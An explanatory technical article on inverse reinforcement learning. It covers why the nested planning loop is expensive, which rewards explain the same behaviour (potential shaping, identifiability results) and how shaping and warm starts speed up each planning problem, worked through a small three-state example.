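# Reducing the computational cost of inverse reinforcement learning and the effect on the recovered reward

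## What inverse reinforcement learning computes and why it is expensive

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies the reward, a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. The demonstrator in IRL is the person or system whose behaviour supplies the data, such as a taxi driver, a physician or a helicopter pilot. Economists have worked on the same inference problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard models of the two fields coincide.

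Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts with a guess at the reward, works out how someone pursuing that reward would behave, compares the result with the demonstrations and revises the guess. Working out the behaviour means solving a full planning problem, and repeating this for every guess takes up most of the computation. Researchers have found many ways to avoid part of this work, but some change the inferred reward.

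### States, values and a small example

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so a discount near 1 gives substantial weight to distant rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

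Three quantities describe how good things are under a given reward. V(s) is the largest expected discounted total that any policy can collect from state s. Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected V of the next state)

The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

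In a small example, three states A, B and G lie in a row. In A and B the agent can "go" one state to the right or "stay". Entering G, an absorbing state, gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Every other step gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can reach G from B in one step, so V(B) = 1. It needs two steps from A, so V(A) = 0.9. Staying once in B and then going gives Q(B, stay) = 0.9, an advantage of −0.1. Staying once in A and then going twice gives Q(A, stay) = 0.81, an advantage of −0.09. A demonstrator who starts in A and maximises this reward chooses "go" twice.

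### Why anyone wants the reward

Recovering a reward can be useful even when the aim is only to reproduce behaviour, although copying the policy looks simpler. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justified this by noting that the field of reinforcement learning assumes the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They also tested a copying rule on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The rule repeated the demonstrator's action in any state where it had a recorded one and acted at random elsewhere. Their IRL method came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few recorded trajectories, far fewer than copying needed, because a handful of reward weights also applies to states that the demonstrator never visited.

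A recovered reward can also help predict behavior. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a reward to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used in training, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route. The same reward lets the model guess a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

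Some people want the reward for its own sake. Kang's examples include health economists who study treatment decisions to learn how physicians trade risk against benefit. For this purpose, a wrong reward is a wrong finding even if it reproduces every decision in the data. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the fitted weight on collisions was −0.077 for a demonstrator who avoided other cars and +0.234 for one who tried to hit as many as possible. The signs make sense, but Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, only that the resulting policy performs about as well as the demonstrator.

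### The nested loop

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Propose a candidate reward.
2. Solve the inner problem, that is, find the optimal policy for this candidate.
3. Compare that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the candidate and return to step 2, until the two match.

In the three-state example, suppose that the candidate reward for entering G is w, and that the first guess is w = −1. The optimal policy in the inner problem is then to stay forever, which gives a discounted count of 0 for entries into G. The demonstrator enters G on the second step and has a count of 0.9, so w is too low. With a step size of 2, the new weight is −1 + 2 × 0.9 = 0.8. Solving the inner problem again gives "go, go", the counts agree, and the loop stops after two planning problems. The recovered reward is 0.8 and the true reward is 1, but any other positive weight would have explained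 the behaviour just as well.

Ng and Russell (2000) encountered this ambiguity in one of the field's first papers, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two of their three algorithms assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy. With the policy fixed, the values are linear in the reward, so the requirement that no other action is better becomes a set of linear inequalities, which a linear program can solve without any loop. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies these inequalities because it makes every policy optimal, so Ng and Russell added heuristics that favour rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is most clearly better than the alternatives. Their third algorithm handles the more realistic case in which the learner has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

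Abbeel and Ng's method also works from trajectories, and it is fully nested. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "in the right lane" or "has just hit a car". For any policy, they compute the feature totals, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature. In each round, the method finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is below a tolerance ε, the method stops. Otherwise, a reinforcement learning algorithm computes the optimal policy for those weights, and the next round includes that policy in the comparison. The guarantee depends on the reward being linear in the features, because a policy whose feature totals match the demonstrator's then gets the same reward under any weights, including the demonstrator's unknown ones. The method can therefore succeed at imitation without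 identifying the reward, so good imitation is weak evidence that a reward is right.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Real demonstrators make mistakes, so there may be no informative reward under which their behaviour is exactly optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore used a probabilistic model, in which the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and paths with less reward are exponentially less likely. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the demonstrated feature totals, meaning that it adds no assumptions beyond what the totals require.

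The 2008 model fits environments where actions have certain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when outcomes are random it favours risky actions, because it treats luck as something the agent can choose. The later causal version removes the fault by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. It replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth version:

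V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The formula for Q is the same as before, except that it uses the soft V. The soft-optimal policy picks action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q(s, a) − V(s) is the soft advantage. Small mistakes are therefore fairly likely, but mistakes that greatly reduce the expected return are rare.

Fitting the reward means raising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Up to a constant, the expected log-likelihood is the demonstrator's average discounted reward minus the soft value of the starting state. For a reward with feature weights θ, its gradient is

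demonstrated feature totals − feature totals predicted by the soft-optimal policy for θ.

The learner computes the demonstrated totals once, from the data. The predicted totals depend on θ through the soft-optimal policy, so they go out of date whenever θ changes. The inner problem enters the method only through the predicted totals, and many of the shortcuts target this term.

In the three-state example, the gradient never reaches zero. The demonstrator never chooses "stay", but a soft-optimal policy always gives it some probability. The policy's predicted total therefore remains below the demonstrator's 0.9, and the weight grows without limit. If the demonstrator occasionally chose "stay", the weight would converge to a finite value.

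The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the horizon, so it is impractical to list them all to get the predicted totals. Ziebart and colleagues used two passes instead. A backward pass, much like value iteration, computes the action probabilities in each state. A forward pass then uses them to propagate probability from the initial state and adds up the expected visits to each state.

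### Counting the cost

Value iteration, the textbook way to solve the inner problem, starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly sweeps over all states and actions, applying the formula for Q to each. Kang proves that each sweep of the soft version multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in the ordinary version. About 6.9/(1 − γ) sweeps are therefore enough to reduce the error a thousandfold when γ is close to 1.

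Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 states and 4 actions, so each sweep updates 65,536 state-action pairs. They used a discount of 0.99 and plotted convergence over 30 rounds of the outer loop. The counts below are for that grid at 0.99 and, for comparison, at two other discounts.

| Discount | Sweeps for a thousandfold error reduction | Updates per inner problem | Updates for 30 candidate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
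| 0.9 | 66 | 4.3 million | 130 million |
| 0.99 | 688 | 45 million | 1.35 billion |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 453 million | 13.6 billion |

Each update also averages over the possible next states, which on a grid are a few neighbouring cells. If every state can lead to every other, the work per sweep rises from |S||A| to |S|²|A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With as many states and actions as this grid has, that is about a billion operations instead of 65,536 updates. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts H|S|²|A| operations for tasks with a fixed number of time steps H. Its method also learns from demonstrations in several environments, so each reward update needs a separate solve for every distinct environment chosen so far.

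The number of reward updates is harder to predict. Abbeel and Ng prove an upper bound proportional to k/((1 − γ)²ε²) times a logarithm, where k is the number of features, γ is the discount and ε is the tolerance on feature totals. For their 64 features, a discount of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01 once the totals are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives over five million updates, before any constant factor. They ran their driving experiments for 30 updates. The bound guarantees that the algorithm terminates, but it is too loose to predict how many updates a run will need.

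A laptop can handle the grid, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Seven robot joints, with ten possible positions and ten possible speeds each, already give 10^14 states. A table that large is impractical, so the inner step becomes a complete reinforcement learning run with neural networks, repeated for each candidate reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop a major bottleneck that makes training slow and unstable.

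Even the 2008 taxi study used an approximation. The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 states and 900,000 possible moves between them, and each destination made a slightly different planning problem. Ziebart and colleagues compared the drivers' routes only with a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which sped up the computation considerably. This restriction changes the model by giving any route outside the class zero probability.

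### Two kinds of cost

A method can save environment interactions, which are steps taken in the world or in a simulator, as well as computing time. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, as with a road map, it can plan by computation alone. Otherwise it has to try actions and see what happens, and the relevant measure is the number of interactions. On a physical robot, this number can matter far more than processor hours, and in the worst case the number needed for exploration grows exponentially with the length of the task.

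Authors tend to report either training time or the number of interactions. Chen and colleagues report training time, which was two to three times faster than the fastest competing methods in most settings. Their method learns from a fixed set of recordings, so its speed-up does not measure a reduction in interactions. Abbeel and Ng counted demonstrations and assumed an exact planner. A tenfold saving on one of these measures may bring no saving on another, so speed-ups from different papers are often not comparable.

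None of these figures describes the recovered reward. An explaining reward is one under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, or soft-optimal if the model assumes that. In the three-state example, a weight of 1 for entering G is an explaining reward. A weight of 0.8 is different but equivalent, since it gives the same optimal policy. A weight of −1 does not explain the behaviour, because under it the demonstrator should never have entered G. The question for any shortcut is therefore which of these three kinds of reward it returns.

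## Which rewards explain the same behaviour

Two quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In the three-state example, the demonstrator goes right twice. A reward of 1 for entering G and 0 for everything else explains this, but so does a reward of 0 for going right and a small negative reward for every "stay". No number of demonstrations can distinguish these two rewards, so an IRL method may return either one and fit the data equally well.

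### Potential shaping

The theorem behind this comes from work on how extra rewards, which engineers often add to guide a learning agent, can backfire. The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

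Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards safely. A potential is a function that assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with Φ = 0 wherever the task ends. Potential shaping adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of every transition from s to s′. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back, so without discounting a full circle earns nothing. According to the theorem, the shaped reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the original, whatever the transition probabilities are.

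The proof is short. The optimal Q satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the average E runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so Q − Φ satisfies the equation that defines Q for the shaped reward. With a discount below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution. Shaping therefore lowers V(s) and every Q-value in state s by Φ(s), which leaves the ranking of actions and every advantage unchanged. Klassen adds that the values of any fixed policy shift in the same way, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

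The argument carries over to a soft-optimal demonstrator. Lowering every Q-value in the state by Φ(s) lowers the soft value by the same amount:

log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) − Φ(s)) = V(s) − Φ(s).

The soft-optimal policy depends only on Q(s, a) − V(s), where the two shifts cancel.

Multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the optimal policies, but it does change a soft-optimal policy, because a mistake then loses ten times as much reward. In the three-state example, a soft-optimal agent in B chooses "go" with probability 0.22 if the reward for entering G is 1, and 0.65 if it is 10. The first figure is so low because the soft V gives extra value to states that offer a choice, which makes lingering attractive. Weights of 0.8 and 1 for entering G are therefore equivalent for an optimal demonstrator but not for a soft-optimal one.

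### In what sense shaping is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward not of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) changes the optimal policy for some environment and original reward. But in a single known environment, many such additions leave the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a penalty of 5 for staying in B alters an advantage, which no potential can do, but the demonstrator should still go right.

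The 1999 proof assumes that nothing is known about the environment, including which transitions are possible. Engineers usually know more. On a grid, for example, they may be unsure where the walls are, but they know that the agent cannot jump from one corner to another. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that potential shaping is still the only safe addition under this kind of partial knowledge, provided that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, two different actions are available that may lead to them. A reward that must keep its meaning across a family of environments can therefore be changed in few ways other than shaping and positive scaling. IRL usually has data from only one environment, so more rewards can explain the same behaviour.

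### The full set of explaining rewards

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the set follows from the definition of the policy. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)].

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that V can be any function. For any choice of V, the resulting reward has V as its soft value function and π as its soft-optimal policy, and no reward outside this family produces π. Kang traces the result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. The last two terms of the reward are potential shaping with potential −V, averaged over next states, so two rewards of the form r(s, a) give the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by shaping of this kind.

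Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state sum to 1, so n entries of the reward remain free. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, a perfectly known soft-optimal policy would determine 49,152 of the reward's 65,536 degrees of freedom. More demonstrations would not determine the other 16,384, one for each state.

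Setting V to zero gives one member of the family, r = log π, which is the logarithm of the policy and requires no inference. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that fitting a reward of this form is equivalent to copying the policy by maximum likelihood. Finding a reward that explains the behaviour is therefore no harder than imitating the behaviour, and by itself adds nothing to imitation.

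For an optimal demonstrator, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, derive the corresponding formula:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a).

The penalty ζ is zero for actions that the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the rest. V is again arbitrary, and −ζ turns out to be the advantage. In the three-state example, with V(G) = 0, the formula gives

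- V(A) − 0.9 · V(B) for going from A,
- 0.1 · V(A) − ζ(A) for staying in A,
- V(B) for going from B,
- 0.1 · V(B) − ζ(B) for staying in B.

The original reward corresponds to V(A) = 0.9, V(B) = 1, ζ(A) = 0.09 and ζ(B) = 0.1. If the penalties ζ(A) and ζ(B) were 5 and 700 instead, the resulting reward would explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well.

The set is larger for an optimal demonstrator because it never makes the mistakes that would show how much worse the other actions are. If a soft-optimal demonstrator stays one time for every ten times it goes, the Q-values of the two actions differ by log 10, or about 2.3. An optimal demonstrator never stays, which is compatible with any gap from zero upwards. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point about demonstrators who act greedily, either always or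 except for an occasional random action. On the grid, data from a demonstrator with one action per state determine only the sign of each penalty. This leaves 16,384 values and the sizes of 49,152 penalties unknown, which together equal the number of entries in the reward.

The all-zero reward, which Ng and Russell's heuristics were meant to avoid, is also in this set, with V and ζ both zero. In the soft-optimal model, it explains only one pattern of random choices. In the three-state example, the demonstrator would have to choose "go" in B about 17% of the time.

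### The advantage as a reward

Shaping by the value function itself, Φ = V, gives a particularly simple member of the set. The shaped reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), and its average over next states is Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage. In the three-state example:

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from A to B | 0 | 0.9 · 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.9 · 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
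| Go from B to G | 1 | 0.9 · 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.9 · 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |

Every state now has a value of zero, which the course notes *Reward Shaping* call remarkable. An agent can therefore pick the best action by comparing immediate rewards, without looking ahead. This is why engineers who shape rewards for speed look for potentials close to V.

The drawback is that G no longer stands out, because entering it gives a reward of 0, the same as moving from A to B. The advantage, in the table's last column, shows which actions the demonstrator prefers and how strongly, but not that the task's reward comes from reaching G. This has no effect on behaviour while the environment stays the same, but it matters a good deal once the environment changes.

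Choosing between such rewards requires a normalisation, an extra condition that selects one of them. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state. In the classic study of bus engine replacement, as Kang explains, that action is "replace the engine", whose cost is assumed to be known. In the three-state example, fixing "stay" at zero selects the original reward from all its shaped versions, and fixing "go" at zero selects the advantage. The demonstrations support both choices equally, so whether the recovered reward is correct depends on whether the researcher was right about the fixed action.

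### What breaks the equivalence

Rewards that differ by shaping lead a planner to the same behaviour if it uses the right discount and plans all the way to the end. Many practical methods use a different discount and stop planning earlier.

Episodes that stop are the first source of trouble. As Jenner and colleagues show, shaping changes the total reward of a path of T steps by

γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

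because all the potentials in between cancel. The starting term is the same for every policy. The final term fades to nothing over an infinite horizon if the potential is bounded, but an episode that ends after a few steps keeps it. Suppose that G has a potential of −2 and the other two states have 0. Entering G then pays 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the agent does better to stay where it is forever. If the agent instead remained in G and went on collecting the shaping term, it would receive 0.2 per step, worth 1.8 at the moment of entry, and the original preference would return. This is why the definition sets the potential to zero in terminal states.

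A fixed time limit has the same effect, since it can end the episode anywhere. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the set of rewards that explain the behaviour in that case. Both V and the reward may vary with time, but V must equal zero at the deadline. If the reward cannot vary with time, most of the ambiguity can disappear. Adding a fixed potential would leave its final term behind and distort behaviour near the deadline, so that behaviour is evidence about the potential. Cao and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal demonstrator's policy then identifies the reward up to a constant, if the terminal reward is known and the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits. A time limit of d + 1 steps is enough when transitions are deterministic, the agent can stay in the starting state, and every state is within d steps of it.

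The shaping terms also fail to cancel if the agent plans with a different discount from the one used in shaping. For example, if B has a potential of 10 and the other states have 0, shaping with the usual discount of 0.9 gives a reward of 9 for going from A to B, −1 for staying in B and −9 for entering G. At a discount of 0.9, staying in B forever has a return of −10 and entering G has a return of −9, so the agent enters G as before. At a discount of 0.5, staying forever has a return of only −2, so the agent never leaves B. Under the original reward it would enter G at either discount. If the shaping uses discount γ, a planner with discount δ acts as if the original reward included an extra (γ − δ)Φ(s) for every state s it reaches. Because of this sensitivity, data from two agents with the same reward and different discounts often identify the reward up to a constant, as Cao and colleagues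 show.

Looking only a fixed number of steps ahead causes a similar failure, because the planner leaves out what the potential would subtract after those steps. With a potential of 10 on B, an agent in B that looks H steps ahead compares a return of −9 for entering G with a return of −10 · (1 − 0.9^H) for staying in B for all H steps. It enters G only if H is at least 22. With the original reward, a planner in A needs to look two steps ahead, and with the advantage it needs to look only one. All three rewards have the same optimal policy, but shortening the planning horizon can affect them very differently.

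Restricting the form of the reward limits which rewards the learner can choose, without changing the agent's behaviour. If the only allowed feature is "has entered G", the learner can no longer choose the advantage or the version with 10 on B, and only positive weights on that feature explain the behaviour. This removes the ambiguity due to shaping, and nothing is lost if the true reward has that form. If it does not, there may be no candidate that explains the behaviour, and the method returns the one that fits best. A common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state. Kang gives the condition on the transition probabilities under which this determines the reward up to a constant.

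Penalising the size of the reward also selects a member of the set, usually without anyone having deliberately chosen it. Jenner and colleagues prove that, for a given weighting of the transitions, each family of rewards related by shaping has exactly one member with the smallest sum of squares. In the three-state example, with equal weights and Φ(G) = 0, that member gives about 0.009 for going from A, −0.088 for staying in A, 0.018 for entering G and −0.098 for staying in B. These values are nearly the advantage, and their squares sum to 0.018, compared with 1 for the original reward. A preference for rewards with few non-zero entries, one of the criteria in *Efficient Reward Identification*, would select the original instead. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses least squares to select a reward, but weights states and actions by how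 often the demonstrator visits them.

When a penalty on the reward's size competes with the fit to the data, it also shrinks the advantages towards zero, so the recovered reward makes the demonstrator look more erratic than it is. If the demonstrator is optimal, the fit does not limit this shrinkage, because a reward that explains the behaviour still explains it when divided by 100.

### What other data would settle

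*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what would remain unknown about a reward given unlimited data from demonstrations or other sources. It allows the reward to depend on the next state, which adds a further ambiguity. If an action can lead to two states, the reward can rise for one and fall for the other without changing the action's average reward, and no policy in that environment would change.

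| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Q-values | Split of the reward between possible next states |
| Soft-optimal policy | Split between next states; potential shaping |
| Optimal policy | Split between next states; potential shaping; size of the penalties |
| Total reward of complete episodes | Shaping with a potential of zero in the starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
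| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | Nothing further |
| Exact comparisons of fragments of episodes | At least the scale of the reward |

None of these sources says anything about transitions that cannot happen.

The last two rows are counterintuitive because noise appears to help. It does so for the same reason that soft-optimal demonstrators are more informative than optimal ones. A person who picks the worse of two fragments 40% of the time must value them almost equally. Without errors, the comparisons show only which fragment the person prefers, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information depends on the precise form of the noise and on seeing every comparison many times. Real people are unlikely to follow the assumed formula, so the information is less reliable in practice than the table suggests.

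They also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when neither is strictly more informative than the other. Q-values determine the potential but not the split between next states, while the total reward of episodes largely does the reverse, determining the split but not the potential. Combining sources is unnecessary for some purposes, such as computing an optimal policy for the same environment. Any single source in the table is sufficient for that except exact comparisons, which fail in some environments with random outcomes.

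### Rewards that almost explain the behaviour

The strict test used so far only determines whether or not a reward explains the demonstrator. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) instead uses a graded measure, the gap between the best total any policy could achieve under a reward and the total the demonstrator's policy achieves. The gap is zero when the reward explains the demonstrator. In the three-state example, a weight of −1 for entering G gives a gap of 0.9, because the demonstrator collects −0.9 and could have collected 0 by staying put. A weight of −0.01 gives a gap of 0.009, so it comes much closer to explaining the demonstrator, although both weights fail the strict test.

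They took this approach because, as they prove, estimating the full set of explaining rewards takes an unreasonable amount of data when the number of states is large, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Judging whether a given reward has a small gap is feasible. In the tabular setting, the number of samples their algorithm needs to learn the transitions grows with the square of the number of states. In the linear setting, it grows with the square of the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. The approach also covers demonstrators known to be suboptimal by an amount within some range.

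The measure suits methods that solve the inner problem only roughly, because their output will often fall just outside the explaining set. However, a small gap means little unless the scale of the reward is fixed in some other way. The all-zero reward has a gap of zero, and shrinking any reward shrinks its gap in proportion, as the weights of −1 and −0.01 illustrate.

### How quickly the data narrow the set

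With limited data, IRL recovers even the part of the reward that demonstrations can identify with some error. Earlier guarantees bounded this error at a rate of 1/√n for n demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improve the rate to 1/n for soft-optimal models with rewards that are linear in known features, so a hundred times as many demonstrations cut the bound by a factor of a hundred instead of ten. The 1/n rate applies both to the squared error in the reward weights and to the mismatch between the demonstrator's trajectories and the recovered policy's, after subtracting the mismatch that the best reward in the class would leave. When the outcome of every action is certain and the class contains a correct reward, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

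Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error in the weights by the curvature of the loss, so a change in the weights that does not affect the fit counts as no error. If the features allow potential shaping, shifting the reward by a potential is such a change. The fast rate therefore describes how quickly the estimate approaches the set of rewards that explain the behaviour, but not where in that set it will land. They also extend the identifiability results from finite tables to continuous states and actions, so the same ambiguity arises for a robot with continuous joint angles as for the agent on the grid.

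## Reward shaping to speed up each planning problem

Some equivalent rewards require much less lookahead than others. An IRL method can use this by adding a shaping term to each candidate reward before solving the inner planning problem. The term makes the problem easier, and the resulting policy is still optimal for the original candidate. The method tries as many candidates as before, so the entire speedup has to come from solving each problem faster.

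### How a potential brings distant reward closer

When a planner looks H steps ahead under a shaped reward, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. The total is the original rewards for those steps, plus γ^H · Φ(s_H) for the final state, minus Φ of the current state, which is the same for every action. The potential at the final state therefore serves as an estimate of all the reward after step H. If Φ equals the optimal value function V, one step of lookahead is enough to choose an optimal action.

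A less accurate potential still helps. If Φ is wrong by at most ε in every state, the planner's estimate for each action is wrong by at most γ^H · ε, so it picks an optimal action whenever 2γ^H · ε is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best. For example, in a task with a single reward of 1 at the goal, a discount of 0.99 and a gap of 0.01, ε can be as large as 1 without shaping, and the planner may need to look 528 steps ahead. A potential accurate to within 0.1 reduces this to 299 steps, and one accurate to within 0.01 reduces it to 69.

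How much computation this saves depends on the solver. In value iteration, each step of lookahead takes one more sweep, so computation falls in proportion to the lookahead. For a learner that must find good action sequences by trial and error, computation can grow exponentially with the horizon. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *EvIL* that a perfect potential would then give an exponential speed-up. They compare the potential to the heuristic in A* search, the standard route-finding method. The heuristic estimates the remaining distance to the goal so that the search can skip most of the map.

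V for the candidate reward is not known in advance, because computing it is part of solving the inner problem. Sapora and colleagues add that even someone who has a strong policy rarely has a good potential. The usual substitute is the critic, a value estimate that many reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the policy. It is likely to be accurate only in states that a good policy visits, whereas shaping matters most early in training, when the agent is in other states. However, an IRL loop can get potentials with little extra computation from the very similar problem it has just solved for the previous candidate reward.

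### Shaping as a warm start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what shaping does to a learner that keeps a table of Q-values. The learner uses Q-learning, which after each step moves one entry of the table a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. Given the same experiences, both learners change their Q-values by the same amounts. In the three-state example, let Φ be the optimal values, 0.9 for A and 1 for B, and suppose the agent stays in B. The first learner starts from zero and receives a shaped reward of −0.1, so the bracketed term in its update is −0.1. The second starts from 1 and receives no reward,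 and the discounted value of its next state is 0.9, so its bracketed term is 0.9 − 1, also −0.1.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state, so under these rules both learners also choose actions with the same probabilities. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, because the proof assumes that both learners see the same sequence of samples. That objection seems too strong for a tabular learner with a fixed potential, because two learners that choose actions with the same probabilities also generate experiences with the same probabilities.

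The same algebra applies to value iteration. Starting from zero with the shaped reward and starting from Φ with the original reward give value estimates that differ only by Φ after each sweep. Shaping a new candidate reward with the previous candidate's values is therefore equivalent to a warm start, and the simplest way to implement it is to keep the old value table and start from that. Wiewiora gives the same advice for tabular problems in general.

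A warm start saves more computation when the outer loop changes the reward less. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount is 0.99, and an update changes each reward by at most 0.01, the optimal values change by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A solver that starts from zero may be wrong by up to 100. To bring the error below 0.1, value iteration needs at most 688 sweeps from zero and 230 from the old values. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, with 30 candidates and only the first solved from scratch, the total falls from 1.35 billion updates to about 480 million. The saving grows as the reward updates get smaller, but there can be none at the start. In the three-state example, the first guess was −1, under which the agent stays put and every value is zero, so starting from the old values was the same as starting from zero.

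A potential can also change while the agent solves a single planning problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) builds the potential from the agent's own value estimates, which improve during training. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), such changes do not alter the optimal policy as long as terminal states keep a potential of zero. But the learning process no longer matches learning from any single choice of starting values, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not apply.

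### Measuring how hard a problem is

A warm start uses the loop's most recent result as its potential. Choosing a potential deliberately requires a measure of planning difficulty that the choice can reduce. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed such a measure, the effective horizon, after computing exact tables for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, including Atari games and small gridworlds. In about two-thirds of these environments, an agent could act optimally by computing the Q-values of a policy that acts at random and choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

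They turned this observation into an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy. At each time step, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random continuations to the end of the episode, averages the total rewards for each sequence, and chooses the first action of the sequence with the highest average. With |A| actions and T time steps, it uses T² · |A|^k · m steps in the environment, or T² · |A|^H, where H = k + log_|A|(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H with which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

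Computing H exactly is rarely possible, so Laidlaw and colleagues prove an upper bound. For k = 1, its main term is the largest value, over the states that an optimal policy visits, of

log [ Q_rand(s, a) · V(s) / Δ(s)² ].

Q_rand is the Q-value of the random policy, V is the optimal value, and Δ is the gap between the best and next-best Q_rand in that state. A small gap makes the problem hard because the algorithm needs many random continuations to identify the better action.

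For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the bound gives an effective horizon of at most 10.2. Across the benchmarks, estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. Both are standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, and DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. In *A Theoretical Explanation of Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues later extended the approach to environments with random outcomes.

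The evidence on shaping is weaker. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan made 77 versions of their gridworlds with shaped rewards. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A cruder measure, the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later reward, had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a higher one for DQN (0.70).

### Cooke and colleagues' potential

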